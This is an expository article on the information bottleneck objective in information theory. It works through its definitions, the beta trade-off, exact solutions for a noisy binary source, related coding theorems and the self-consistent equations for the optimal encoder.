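# The information bottleneck objective: trading compression of an input against information about a target

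## The problem: what is compressed, what is kept and what beta sets

The information bottleneck is a method in information theory for summarising one random quantity while keeping what it reveals about another. It starts from an observed input X, a target Y that represents what matters about X, and their joint distribution p(x,y), which gives the probability of each pair of values. The method looks for a summary T, made from X, that carries few bits about X and many about Y. Those aims conflict, and a number called beta sets the balance between them. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) named the method in *The information bottleneck method*, and researchers have since used it to cluster words and documents, design quantisers and train neural networks. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the same mathematical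 problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who wanted a tool for studying the information two sources share.

Tishby and colleagues' main example in 1999 was speech. A transcript of a spoken sentence needs orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave, yet it keeps all the words. To use rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, someone must first supply a distortion function, a rule for scoring how bad each imperfect reproduction is. Nobody can write down the right rule for speech, since it depends on the auditory system and on the sounds a person heard early in life. Tishby and colleagues replaced this rule with a second variable. Pairing each recording with its transcript makes whatever in the sound helps predict the transcript relevant. Pairing the same recordings with the speaker's name instead makes the voice relevant and most of the wording irrelevant.

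Nobody has an efficient way to compute the best summary for arbitrary X and Y. Most of what mathematicians know about the trade-off comes from particular pairs they can work through in detail.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

All logarithms here have base 2, so the unit is the bit. The entropy of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

measures how uncertain X is before anyone looks. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once someone knows Y.

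Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Learning that a fair die came up even cuts the possible rolls from six to three. The entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the roll and its parity share 1 bit of information. This mutual information, I(X;Y), stays the same if X and Y are swapped, and it is zero only when they are independent. Its conditional version, I(X;T|Y), is the information that X and T share, on average, when Y is already known.

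The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per symbol that a code designed for Q uses when the symbols follow P. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of 3/4, the divergence is 0.21 bits. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.19 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y)) averaged over x.

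As an example, suppose we toss a fair penny, nickel and dime. X records the penny and the nickel, and Y records the penny and the dime. X has 2 bits of entropy and shares exactly 1 bit, the outcome of the penny toss, with Y.

### The objective and its two conventions

The joint distribution p(x,y) stays fixed throughout. The only free choice is the encoder, p(t|x), which gives each input x a probability for each symbol t of the summary. An encoder can be a plain function with one symbol per input, or it can involve chance. In its constrained form the problem is to find

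the largest I(T;Y) such that I(X;T) ≤ R.

The bottleneck curve gives the largest possible I(T;Y) when I(X;T) is at most R, as a function of R. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy instead minimize I(X;T) while keeping I(T;Y) above a threshold, which gives the same curve with its axes swapped. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) proved in *Bottleneck Problems* that T never needs more symbols than X has.

The alternative is to put a price on relevant information and minimise the bottleneck Lagrangian,

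I(X;T) − beta · I(T;Y),

over all encoders. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, give the practical reason for preferring it: it removes an awkward nonlinear constraint.

Many papers instead maximise I(T;Y) − b · I(X;T), and usually call b "beta" as well. Dividing the Lagrangian above by −beta gives this expression with b = 1/beta, so both give the same encoders. For example, b = 0.2 corresponds to beta = 5, and the range of b from 0 to 1 corresponds to beta from infinity down to 1. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) first proves its result for b = 1/2, which is beta = 2. The safest way to tell which convention a paper uses is to check which information term carries the multiplier. Papers also use different letters for the variables. *On the Information Bottleneck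 Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) uses U for the summary, and *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses T for the input.

The objective penalizes I(X;T) rather than the entropy of T, and the two differ when the encoder is random. Suppose T is a fresh coin toss unrelated to X. Its entropy is 1 bit, but it contains no information about X, so the penalty is zero. I(X;T) measures how much T narrows down the possible inputs. When H(X|T) is 2 bits, a typical symbol t leaves about four equally likely inputs.

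Goldfeld and Polyanskiy connect these bits to a measurable quantity, the message rate in a coding problem. A sender sees a long block of independent draws of X and transmits a message. For each hidden Y, the receiver returns a probability distribution over its values and incurs a penalty of log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest message rate that keeps the average penalty at or below D is the smallest I(X;T) with H(Y|T) ≤ D. This is the bottleneck problem with a relevance threshold of H(Y) − D. The correspondence depends on long blocks. Asoodeh and Calmon object that for a single draw, mutual information only bounds what a user probably cares about, such as the chance of guessing Y correctly, so they study other measures.

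### What the Markov condition rules out

Every version of the problem carries the condition T-X-Y: given X, the summary T is independent of Y. Written out,

p(x,y,t) = p(x) p(y|x) p(t|x).

The last factor depends on x and not on y. An encoder may use X and private randomness, and nothing else.

Without this condition, T could lower the objective without summarizing X. In the three-coin case, let T be the dime. Since X does not include the dime, I(X;T) is 0, while I(T;Y) is 1 bit. The objective would equal −beta, which is below 0 for any positive beta, even though T has nothing to do with X. The Markov condition excludes this choice because the dime cannot be determined from the penny and the nickel. Likewise, a transcript made from a muffled recording cannot recover words that the recording leaves undetermined, however useful they would be.

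The condition that T and Y are independent given X has no causal content. Conditional independence is symmetric, so T-X-Y and Y-X-T are the same statement, and papers draw the arrows either way. Y may cause X, as when words produce the sound of speech, or X may cause Y, as when an annotator labels a photograph. The same condition applies in both cases because it describes how T arises from X and leaves open how X and Y came to be related.

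T is also not a hidden variable. Tishby and colleagues say in a footnote that the chain is "not a modeling assumption". A hidden-variable model might suppose that an unseen topic produces both the words of a document and its label. The chain would then be X-T-Y, and X would give no further information about Y once T was known. The bottleneck does not assume this. If T records only the nickel, the penny still links X to Y. The order X-T-Y does hold for encoders that keep everything relevant, and these encoders become important when beta is large.

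### Waste, loss and the data processing inequality

The chain rule for mutual information splits what T shares with the pair (X,Y) in two ways:

I(X;T) + I(T;Y|X) = I(X,Y;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The Markov condition makes I(T;Y|X) zero, which leaves

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

Every bit that T carries about X therefore falls under one of two headings. Either it is also information about Y, or it is information about X that someone who already knew Y would still find new. Call the second kind waste. Waste cannot be negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), which is the data processing inequality: a summary cannot tell more about Y than it tells about X. Splitting I(X,T;Y) in the same manner gives

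I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T),

so I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y) either. The remainder I(X;Y|T) is relevant information that the summary has dropped. Call it loss.

Four encoders for the three-coin case, with all quantities in bits:

| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Waste | Loss | I(X;T) − beta · I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nickel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penny | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − beta |
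| Both coins | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − beta |

Substituting the first identity into the Lagrangian turns it into

I(X;T|Y) − (beta − 1) · I(T;Y).

In this form, each bit of waste adds one unit to the objective. Each relevant bit lowers the objective by beta − 1, because it subtracts beta but adds one for its own storage. The second identity lets us rewrite the objective as waste plus (beta − 1) times loss, plus a constant that no encoder can change. An optimal encoder therefore always removes waste when it can do so without increasing loss, and beta sets how much loss is acceptable to remove more. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) discusses the rewritten objective with gamma as the multiplier and prints gamma = beta + 1, but the algebra gives gamma = beta − 1.

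If beta is at most 1, neither term of the rewritten objective can be negative. An encoder that ignores X makes both terms zero, so no encoder can do better than this trivial solution. Each bit of information about the target lowers the objective by beta, but storing that bit raises it by at least 1. The 1999 paper describes the collapse to a single point at beta = 0, but the same solution remains optimal up to beta = 1, and usually for some range above it.

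### The curve and its slope

Asoodeh and Calmon list the main properties of the bottleneck curve, which is plotted with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical. The curve starts at the origin and reaches its maximum, I(X;Y), by the time I(X;T) equals H(X). It never rises above the diagonal or falls below the straight line from the origin to (H(X), I(X;Y)).

The upper edge of the attainable region is also concave, meaning that each further bit about X brings no more information about Y than the bit before. This follows from a construction that Bruno and Vaccaro describe. Any two encoders can be combined into one that tosses a biased coin, independent of X and Y, before each use, runs the encoder the coin selects, and records the choice in T. Both information terms of the combined encoder are then weighted averages of the originals. For example, mixing "record the penny" and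 "record nothing" in equal proportions gives half a bit on each axis. Any point on the segment between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the upper edge cannot dip below that segment.

Encoders with the same Lagrangian value lie on a straight line of slope 1/beta in this plane, and a lower value means a higher line. Minimising the Lagrangian means raising the line until it just touches the curve. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the contact point is 1/beta. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) describes the multiplier in the reciprocal convention as the slope itself. Raising beta flattens the line and moves the contact point to the right. Some curves have straight stretches, where a single beta gives many contact points.

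In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) interpret the slope as a rate of exchange, with the method giving up 1/beta bits about Y to save one bit about X. For example, let X be two fair bits sent over a noisy line, and let Y be the output. The line delivers the first bit with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3, independently, and leaves a blank for any bit it doesn't deliver. For blanks of this kind, Asoodeh and Calmon's formula implies that each bit of information T keeps about the first input bit provides 0.8 bits about Y, and each bit it keeps about the second provides 0.3. T keeps an input bit only if this rate exceeds 1/beta. At beta = 1.2 the threshold is 0.83, so the best T is empty. At beta = 2 it is 0.5, and T keeps only the first bit. At beta = 5 it is 0.2, and T keeps both. With other kinds of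 noise, T often changes gradually as beta increases, and the optimal encoder has to satisfy three linked conditions, the self-consistent equations, which seldom have a closed-form solution.

The empty summary at beta = 1.2 deserves a second look, because it shows that passing 1 is necessary but not enough. What counts is the curve's slope at the origin. Tishby and colleagues described their curves as leaving the origin with infinite slope. That cannot be right, since the curve lies under the diagonal and so starts with a slope of at most 1. Asoodeh and Calmon give its exact value as the largest possible ratio

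D(Q_Y‖P_Y) / D(Q_X‖P_X),

where P_X and P_Y are the actual distributions of X and Y, Q_X is any other distribution of the input, and Q_Y is the distribution of Y that it produces through p(y|x).

The formula makes sense if one thinks about the most efficient way to start encoding. Suppose T emits the same uninformative symbol almost always and, very rarely, a second symbol after which the input has distribution Q_X. Each appearance of the rare symbol gives about D(Q_X‖P_X) bits about the input and about D(Q_Y‖P_Y) bits about the target. The largest possible ratio of target bits to input bits is the initial slope, and the trivial solution remains optimal until beta exceeds the reciprocal of that slope. For the noisy line, the slope is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.25. Wu and colleagues found thresholds of around 500 in experiments with very noisy labels, where a user who tried only a few modest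 values of beta would have concluded that there was nothing to learn.

### Large beta and sufficient statistics

At the other extreme, as beta grows without limit, the optimal encoder's loss falls to zero. To see how fast, compare it with a full copy, T = X, which has no loss and a waste of H(X|Y). The optimal encoder's waste plus (beta − 1) times its loss can't exceed the same sum for the copy, so its loss is at most H(X|Y)/(beta − 1). In the three-coin case, where H(X|Y) is 1 bit, a beta of 101 guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 bits.

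In the limit, T is sufficient in the statistical sense. A sufficient statistic of X for Y is a function of X that keeps everything X reveals about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The same equation defines sufficiency for random encoders. (*The Dual Information Bottleneck*, from 2020, gives the equation in this form; Goldfeld and Polyanskiy print I(X;T) on one side where I(T;Y) belongs.) X itself is sufficient, so sufficiency alone is too weak to define a good summary. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, which makes it the coarsest. It also has the smallest I(X;T) of any sufficient summary.

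For finite X, Shalizi and Crutchfield show that the minimal sufficient statistic merges two inputs x and x' exactly when p(y|x) = p(y|x') for every y. In the three-coin case, this merges inputs that differ only in the nickel and leaves the penny. The table above shows that the copy, T = X, is one bit worse than the penny at every finite beta. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (Park, Fahs and Assaad, 2026) names T = X as an optimal encoder in the limit of infinite beta, which is true if only loss counts. But the optimum's waste never exceeds that of the minimal statistic, so as its loss goes to zero, the optimum approaches the minimal statistic rather than the copy, up to a relabelling or splitting of symbols.

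Inputs that predict Y identically can be merged before solving a bottleneck problem, whatever the value of beta. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that replacing X with a sufficient statistic S leaves the minimum of the Lagrangian unchanged. Any encoder for X can be averaged over the inputs that share a value of S. This doesn't change the joint distribution of T and Y, because those inputs all predict Y identically, and it cannot increase the information T carries about the input.

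In practice, there may be no inputs with identical predictions to merge. No two recordings of a sentence give exactly the same probabilities over transcripts, so an exact minimal sufficient statistic of the sound could be the sound itself. A similar problem arises in classical statistics, where the size of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample except for a special class of distributions, the exponential families. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, from 2017, therefore treats bottleneck summaries as approximate minimal sufficient statistics. At finite beta, the encoder can merge inputs whose predictions are close but not identical. It can also merge them partially, by assigning an input to several symbols with different probabilities.

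Shalizi and Crutchfield called the linear trade-off and the particular value of beta ad hoc choices. They thought this was acceptable for someone designing a lossy code, but that a scientist who wants the structure of a natural process should keep all the predictive information and use the exact partition.

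## A coin and its noisy copy: a case with an exact formula

In the smallest nontrivial case, X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that noise flips with probability a, where a is between 0 and 1/2. The two values of X predict Y differently, so merging them would lose information about Y, and the minimal sufficient statistic is X itself. Compressing X below one bit therefore means describing it unreliably, and some unreliable descriptions lose less information about Y than others.

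### The best summary is another noisy copy

The cheapest way is to flip X with some probability q and record the result as T. Let h(p), the binary entropy function, be the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Someone who sees T still has h(q) bits of uncertainty about X, so

I(X;T) = 1 − h(q).

T and Y differ when exactly one of the two flips happens. The probability of that is a(1 − q) + q(1 − a), which information theorists write as a∗q. Hence

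I(T;Y) = 1 − h(a∗q).

When a = q = 0.1, a∗q is 0.18, and T carries 0.531 bits about X and 0.320 bits about Y. X carries 0.531 bits about Y, so T keeps 60 per cent of the relevant information using 53 per cent of the bits a full copy would need. Waste and loss are both 0.211 bits, but only because a and q are equal.

A more obvious encoder that also keeps 0.531 bits about X copies X perfectly 53.1 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves a blank. It keeps 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits about Y. The flipping encoder keeps more, even though its user never knows which symbols are wrong. This is because the copying encoder uses its bits to give complete certainty about some values of X, and the noise between X and Y then removes part of that certainty.

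Each q belongs to one beta. The slope of the bottleneck curve is 1/beta, and differentiating both formulas with respect to q gives

1/beta = (1 − 2a) · log[(1 − a∗q)/(a∗q)] / log[(1 − q)/q].

For a = q = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.552, so beta is about 1.81. The threshold comes from letting q approach 1/2, where T stops saying anything about X. A short calculation shows that a∗q is closer to 1/2 than q is by a factor of 1 − 2a. Near 1/2 each logarithm is proportional to that distance, so their ratio tends to 1 − 2a and the whole expression to (1 − 2a)². T is therefore useless unless beta exceeds

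1/(1 − 2a)²,

which is 1.5625 when a = 0.1. With a = 0.3 the threshold is 6.25, and with a = 0.45 it is 100. The square is there because a slight tilt in the odds of a fair bit yields information in proportion to the square of the tilt, and the noise shrinks every tilt by 1 − 2a on its way to Y.

For a = 0.1, with information in bits:

| q | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | up to 1.5625 |
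| 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 1.570 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 1.597 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 1.657 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 1.811 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 2.720 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.531 | infinite |

Just above the threshold, the encoder is very sensitive to beta, and raising beta by about 2 per cent lowers q from 0.5 to 0.3. When beta is large, q falls slowly, and no finite beta makes T an exact copy of the input. The noisy line with blanks was different because T either kept each input bit whole or dropped it.

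At beta = 1.81, a perfect copy of X scores 0.038 on the Lagrangian, an empty summary scores 0, and the noisy copy scores −0.048, where lower is better. Anyone who compared only the perfect copy with the empty summary would discard X at every beta below 1.88 and miss the useful encoders between 1.5625 and 1.88. Programmers can also test solvers against exact values like these, as Agmon (2023) did with a = 0.3 in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*.

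### Splitting the prior: posteriors and envelopes

We have not yet shown that the flip is the best possible encoder. The proof uses a geometric picture from the 1970s. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (Hsu, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2018) sets it out as a procedure and credits it to Witsenhausen and Wyner.

The prior probability that X is 1 is 1/2. Seeing the symbol t changes this probability to r, which determines the whole posterior because X is binary. The posteriors of all the symbols, weighted by how often each symbol appears, must average to 1/2. Conversely, any set of posteriors and weights that averages to 1/2 comes from an encoder, which Bayes' rule gives as p(t|x) = p(t)p(x|t)/p(x). Choosing an encoder is therefore equivalent to choosing posteriors and weights that average to 1/2.

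The Markov condition makes this picture useful. Since T affects predictions of Y only through X, a symbol with posterior r leaves Y equal to 1 with probability a∗r, whatever else is true of the encoder. The Lagrangian then becomes

H(X) − beta · H(Y) + the average over symbols of φ(r), where φ(r) = beta · h(a∗r) − h(r).

The first two terms are constants, so we only need to find points r that average to 1/2 and make the average value of φ at those points as low as possible.

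The lower convex envelope of φ is the highest convex curve that never rises above the graph of φ. Its height at 1/2 is the lowest average any split can reach. If the envelope touches the graph at 1/2, splitting gains nothing and the trivial solution is optimal. If it lies below the graph there, it is straight around 1/2. The ends of that straight piece are the optimal posteriors, and the position of 1/2 between them determines their weights.

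For the noisy bit, taking second derivatives shows that φ curves upward exactly where

(beta − 1)(1 − 2a)² · r(1 − r) ≤ a(1 − a).

The left side is largest at r = 1/2. When beta is at most 1/(1 − 2a)², the inequality holds everywhere, so φ is convex and the best T is empty. This is the same threshold as before, but the argument now proves that no encoder of any kind can do better. Above this threshold, φ has a hump in the middle and a dip on either side. The graph is symmetric, so the dips are equally deep and the string runs level between them, from q to 1 − q. Because 1/2 is halfway between these points, the optimal T has two equally likely symbols with posteriors q and 1 − q, which is X flipped with probability q. Setting the slope of φ to zero at q gives the earlier formula for beta. At beta = 1.81, φ is 0.763 at the dips and 0.811 at the hump, so the noisy copy beats an empty summary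 by 0.048.

The function φ does not depend on the distribution of X, so the same picture applies to biased bits. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3, with a = 0.1 and beta = 1.81 as before. The dips stay at 0.1 and 0.9, so the two symbols keep the same posteriors. Since 0.3 lies a quarter of the way along the string from 0.1 to 0.9, the symbol with posterior 0.9 appears a quarter of the time. By Bayes' rule, the encoder now misreports 25 per cent of the ones but only 3.6 per cent of the zeros.

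Hsu and colleagues see a practical advantage in the fact that a small error in estimating the distribution of X changes the weights but not the optimal posteriors. This holds only while the prior lies between the dips, and it assumes exact knowledge of the noise. If X is 1 with probability 0.05, the prior is outside the dips, where the string and the graph coincide, and the best T at beta = 1.81 carries no information about X. If the probability is 0.1, the prior is exactly at a dip, so the threshold is 1.81, compared with 1.5625 for a fair bit.

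Pulling the string tight over the top of the graph solves the opposite problem, called the privacy funnel, in which T must carry a given amount of information about X and reveal as little as possible about Y. For the fair bit, the copy-or-blank encoder achieves this minimum, according to the formula that Hsu and colleagues derive. Every encoder that keeps 0.531 bits about X therefore keeps between 0.282 and 0.320 bits about Y.

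### Mrs. Gerber's Lemma

The envelope handles one beta at a time. An inequality known as Mrs. Gerber's Lemma gives the entire curve at once. Write h⁻¹(u) for the probability between 0 and 1/2 whose binary entropy is u. For a binary X, a Y that differs from it by independent flips of probability a, and any T made from X alone,

H(Y|T) ≥ h(a ∗ h⁻¹(H(X|T))).

The lemma sets a floor under the uncertainty that remains about Y, given how much remains about X. That is the part of the solution a formula for one encoder cannot supply, namely a limit on all the others. If I(X;T) is at most R, then H(X|T) is at least 1 − R, and the lemma gives

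I(T;Y) ≤ 1 − h(a ∗ h⁻¹(1 − R)).

Flipping the bit with probability q = h⁻¹(1 − R) attains this bound, so its right-hand side is the bottleneck curve. For a bit that is 1 with probability p, Asoodeh and Calmon give the curve as h(p ∗ a) − h(a ∗ h⁻¹(h(p) − R)).

For a single symbol t, the uncertainty about Y is a function of the uncertainty u about X, g(u) = h(a ∗ h⁻¹(u)). The proof needs only that g is convex, because then its average over the symbols is at least its value at the average, which is the lemma. Cheng (2014), in *Generalization of Mrs. Gerber's Lemma*, found a short proof that g is convex. The sign of the second derivative of g depends on an expression that is concave in a between 0 and 1/2. That expression is non-negative with no noise and with complete noise, so it cannot be negative anywhere between. The argument also works with any function f in place of h⁻¹, provided that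 f takes values between 0 and 1/2 and h(f(u)) is convex.

### From noisy sequences to the bottleneck, 1973 to 1975

Wyner and Ziv (1973) proved the original result, which did not involve T, in *A theorem on the entropy of certain binary sequences and applications*. They considered a block of n bits sent over a line that flips each bit independently with probability a. If the block has an entropy of at least h(α) per bit before transmission, it has at least h(α∗a) per bit afterwards, however the bits in the block depend on one another.

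For example, a block with 0.469 bits of entropy per position has at least 0.680 bits per position after 10 per cent noise. Independent coins that land heads one time in ten reach this minimum. A block in which 46.9 per cent of the positions hold fair coins and the rest hold constants starts with the same entropy but has 0.718 bits per position after the noise. Wyner and Ziv wanted the theorem for three problems in communication among several users, two of which had been open for some time.

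A year later, Witsenhausen (1974) extended the result to every binary channel in *Entropy inequalities for discrete channels*. He found that the bound for one use of such a channel is also the right bound per symbol for long sequences. With larger alphabets, the one-use bound need not be convex. When it isn't, the bound for sequences is its lower convex envelope.

The summary variable arrived with Witsenhausen and Wyner (1975), in *A conditional entropy bound for a pair of discrete random variables*. They defined F(x) as the smallest possible H(Y|T) when H(X|T) equals x, under the Markov condition. For the noisy bit with a = 0.1, F(0.469) is 0.680. Datta, Hirche and Winter (2018), in *Convexity and Operational Interpretation of the Quantum Information Bottleneck Function*, write the conversion to the bottleneck curve as

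largest I(T;Y) at limit R = H(Y) − F(H(X) − R).

Asoodeh and Calmon also credit the 1975 paper with proving that, for n independent pairs, encoding the whole block together gains nothing per pair over the best encoder for a single pair. The curve computed for one coin can therefore also describe the per-coin limits of codes that encode millions of coins together.

One such limit concerns coding with a helper. A receiver must recover a long block of Y exactly. A transmitter that sees Y sends a compressed description over the main link, and a helper that sees only X sends a message over a separate link. Wyner, and independently Ahlswede and Körner, showed that when the helper can send R bits per symbol, the main link needs H(Y) minus the value of the bottleneck curve at R, also in bits per symbol.

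For the noisy bit with a = 0.1, the main link needs 1 bit per symbol if the helper sends nothing, 0.680 if the helper sends 0.531, and 0.469 if the helper sends all of X. In the middle case the two links together carry 1.211 bits, more than the main link would need alone, so a helper is worth having only if its link is cheaper. Beta is the cost of a bit on the main link divided by the cost of a bit from the helper, and minimising the total cost is the same as minimising the Lagrangian. If main-link bits cost less than 1.5625 times as much as helper bits, the helper should send nothing.

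Ahlswede and Csiszár applied the curve to hypothesis testing, which doesn't require reconstructing anything. In Asoodeh and Calmon's account, a statistician has the full record of Y and a compressed record of X, and must decide whether the two are dependent in the known way or independent. If the statistician fixes a tolerated chance of missing a real dependence, the chance of declaring a dependence where none exists falls exponentially with the number of (X, Y) pairs, at a rate equal to the height of the bottleneck curve. With X compressed to 0.531 bits per symbol, 100 pairs reduce that chance to roughly 2⁻³², compared with 2⁻⁵³ when X is uncompressed.

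### A remote source, and how fast codes fail

If the main link disappears, the receiver has only the description of X and must assign probabilities to the values of Y. This is the coding problem with logarithmic loss, a penalty of log(1/probability), and its limit is the bottleneck curve. Engineers call Y a remote source because the encoder observes only X, a noisy version of Y. Wu and Joudeh (2025), in *Strong Converse Exponent for Remote Lossy Source Coding*, credit the idea to Dobrushin and Tsybakov, who also showed how to reduce the problem to ordinary compression of X by scoring each reproduction on its average distortion given X.

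Under logarithmic loss that average has a familiar form. If the input was x and the receiver reports the distribution Q, the expected penalty is

H(Y|X=x) + D(p(y|x)‖Q).

No code can reduce the entropy term. The divergence is the extra loss caused by compression, and it serves as the distortion function that the speech example lacked.

The penalty can also be read as a limit on the length of a list of candidates. Suppose the receiver must keep the penalty at or below Δ bits per symbol for a block of n hidden symbols. The report must then give the true block a probability of at least 2 to the power −nΔ, and at most 2 to the power nΔ different blocks can have a probability that high. A report is therefore as good as a list of that many candidates. For 1,000 noisy bits with a = 0.1, a message slightly longer than 531 bits lets the receiver narrow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks to a list of about 2⁶⁸⁰.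 If the encoder saw Y directly, a message of the same length could narrow the list to about 2⁴⁶⁹. The first list is about 2²¹¹ times longer because 0.211 bits per symbol of its message describe noise.

How quickly codes approach these limits as n grows was an open question until Wu and Joudeh (2025), in *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems*, proved exact exponents on both sides of the curve. When the rate R is above the limit, the probability that the best code misses the target Δ falls like 2 to the power −nE. In the letters used here, E is the result of three nested choices over the frequencies Q that occur in a block:

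min over Q(x), then max over Q(t|x) with I(X;T) ≤ R, then min over Q(y|x,t) with H(Y|T) ≥ Δ,

of the quantity D(Q(x,y)‖p(x,y)) + I(Y;T|X), where Q also determines the entropies and informations. The order follows the order of events. The observed block may have unusual frequencies. The encoder sees them and picks the best T it can afford, and after that the hidden block may still come out badly. The divergence measures how improbable such frequencies are.

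The last term, I(Y;T|X), would be zero if the Markov condition held inside every block. The condition holds for the source, but in a finite block the noise can correlate by chance with the symbols the encoder chose, and the most likely failures can arise this way. Earlier proof techniques imposed the condition throughout and gave only a looser upper bound on E.

Below the limit, the chance of success goes to zero instead, at a rate F that Wu and Joudeh also determined exactly. The formula for F includes a penalty for every bit by which I(X;T) exceeds R. When a = 0, X and Y are the same fair bit and the formula gives F = 1 − R − Δ, which we can check by counting. With R = 0.5, Δ = 0.4 and 1,000 bits, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, each with a list of 2⁴⁰⁰ candidates. Together the lists cover at most 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, so the code succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

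The list view also connects the remote-source problem to the helper problem. Suppose the transmitter on the main link also receives the helper's message. It then has the receiver's list and needs to send only the true block's position on it, which takes nΔ bits. Wu and Joudeh use this to turn any code for one problem into a code for the other with the same probability of error. In the original helper problem, the transmitter does not receive the helper's message. The limiting rates and F are the same there, but E is known only as an upper bound on how fast the probability of error can fall.

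## Four inputs and two labels: the optimality conditions and the alternating algorithm

When X is a single bit, one number describes each posterior, and we can find the best summary from the envelope of a curve. When X can take more values, the posterior has more coordinates and the curve becomes a surface in several dimensions. Most users of the method therefore search for an encoder that satisfies the necessary conditions for optimality. A small table is enough to show how this works.

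Let X take four equally likely values, and let Y be a label that is 0 or 1.

| Input | p(x) | p(y=1\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| x₃ | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| x₄ | 0.25 | 0.1 |

X has 2 bits of entropy and shares 0.405 bits with Y. No two inputs give the same distribution over Y, so the minimal sufficient statistic is again X. But x₁ and x₂ give nearly the same distribution, and so do x₃ and x₄. A summary that records only the input's pair needs 1 bit instead of 2 and keeps 0.390 bits about Y. At beta = 5, this summary scores −0.951 on the Lagrangian, against −0.023 for a full copy of X. It is close to optimal, but some encoders score lower.

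### Deriving the optimal encoder

The derivation uses natural logarithms because they make the derivatives simpler, so information is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Changing the units multiplies both terms of the Lagrangian by the same constant, so the best encoder stays the same.

Raise one entry of the encoder, p(t|x), by a small amount ε, and ignore for the moment that the entries for each x must add up to 1. Two other distributions change with it:

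p(t) rises by p(x) · ε,

p(t|y) rises by p(x|y) · ε, for every y.

The first change follows from p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x. The second follows from p(t|y) = Σ p(t|x) p(x|y), which uses the Markov condition. Without this condition, the sum would contain p(t|x,y), the probability of the symbol given both the input and the target. Because T is made from X alone, p(t|x,y) equals p(t|x), so the whole objective is a function of the encoder.

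Now differentiate the two information terms. Written out, I(X;T) is the sum of p(x) p(t|x) ln[p(t|x)/p(t)] over all x and t, and its rate of change is

p(x) · ln[p(t|x)/p(t)].

The logarithms also contribute a +p(x) and a −p(x), which cancel. In the same way, I(T;Y) changes at the rate

p(x) · Σ p(y|x) ln[p(t|y)/p(t)],

where the sum runs over y. By Bayes' rule the ratio p(t|y)/p(t) equals p(y|t)/p(y), so the expression compares what t predicts about Y with what one would predict without seeing t.

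The entries for each x do have to add up to 1, so probability given to one symbol must come from another. At an optimum no such transfer can lower the objective, which means that the Lagrangian's rate of change must be the same for every symbol the input uses. Call the common value p(x) · λ(x), where λ(x) is the multiplier for the normalisation of that row. Dividing by p(x) gives

ln[p(t|x)/p(t)] − beta · Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|t)/p(y)] = λ(x).

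The remaining sum is a difference of two divergences:

Σ p(y|x) ln[p(y|t)/p(y)] = D[p(y|x)‖p(y)] − D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)].

The first divergence does not involve t, so it can move to the right-hand side and join λ(x). Taking exponentials then gives the form of the encoder:

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−beta · D[p(y|x)‖p(y|t)]) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the row add up to 1. The two distributions on the right come from the encoder:

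p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x),

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t), with p(x|t) = p(t|x) p(x)/p(t),

both summed over x. These three are the self-consistent equations. An input prefers symbols whose prediction of Y is close to its own, and it also leans towards symbols that are already common. Beta controls how sharply closeness counts.

We can check the first equation against the noisy coin. With two equally likely symbols and a flip probability of q, it reduces to the same relation between q and beta that we found from the slope of the curve.

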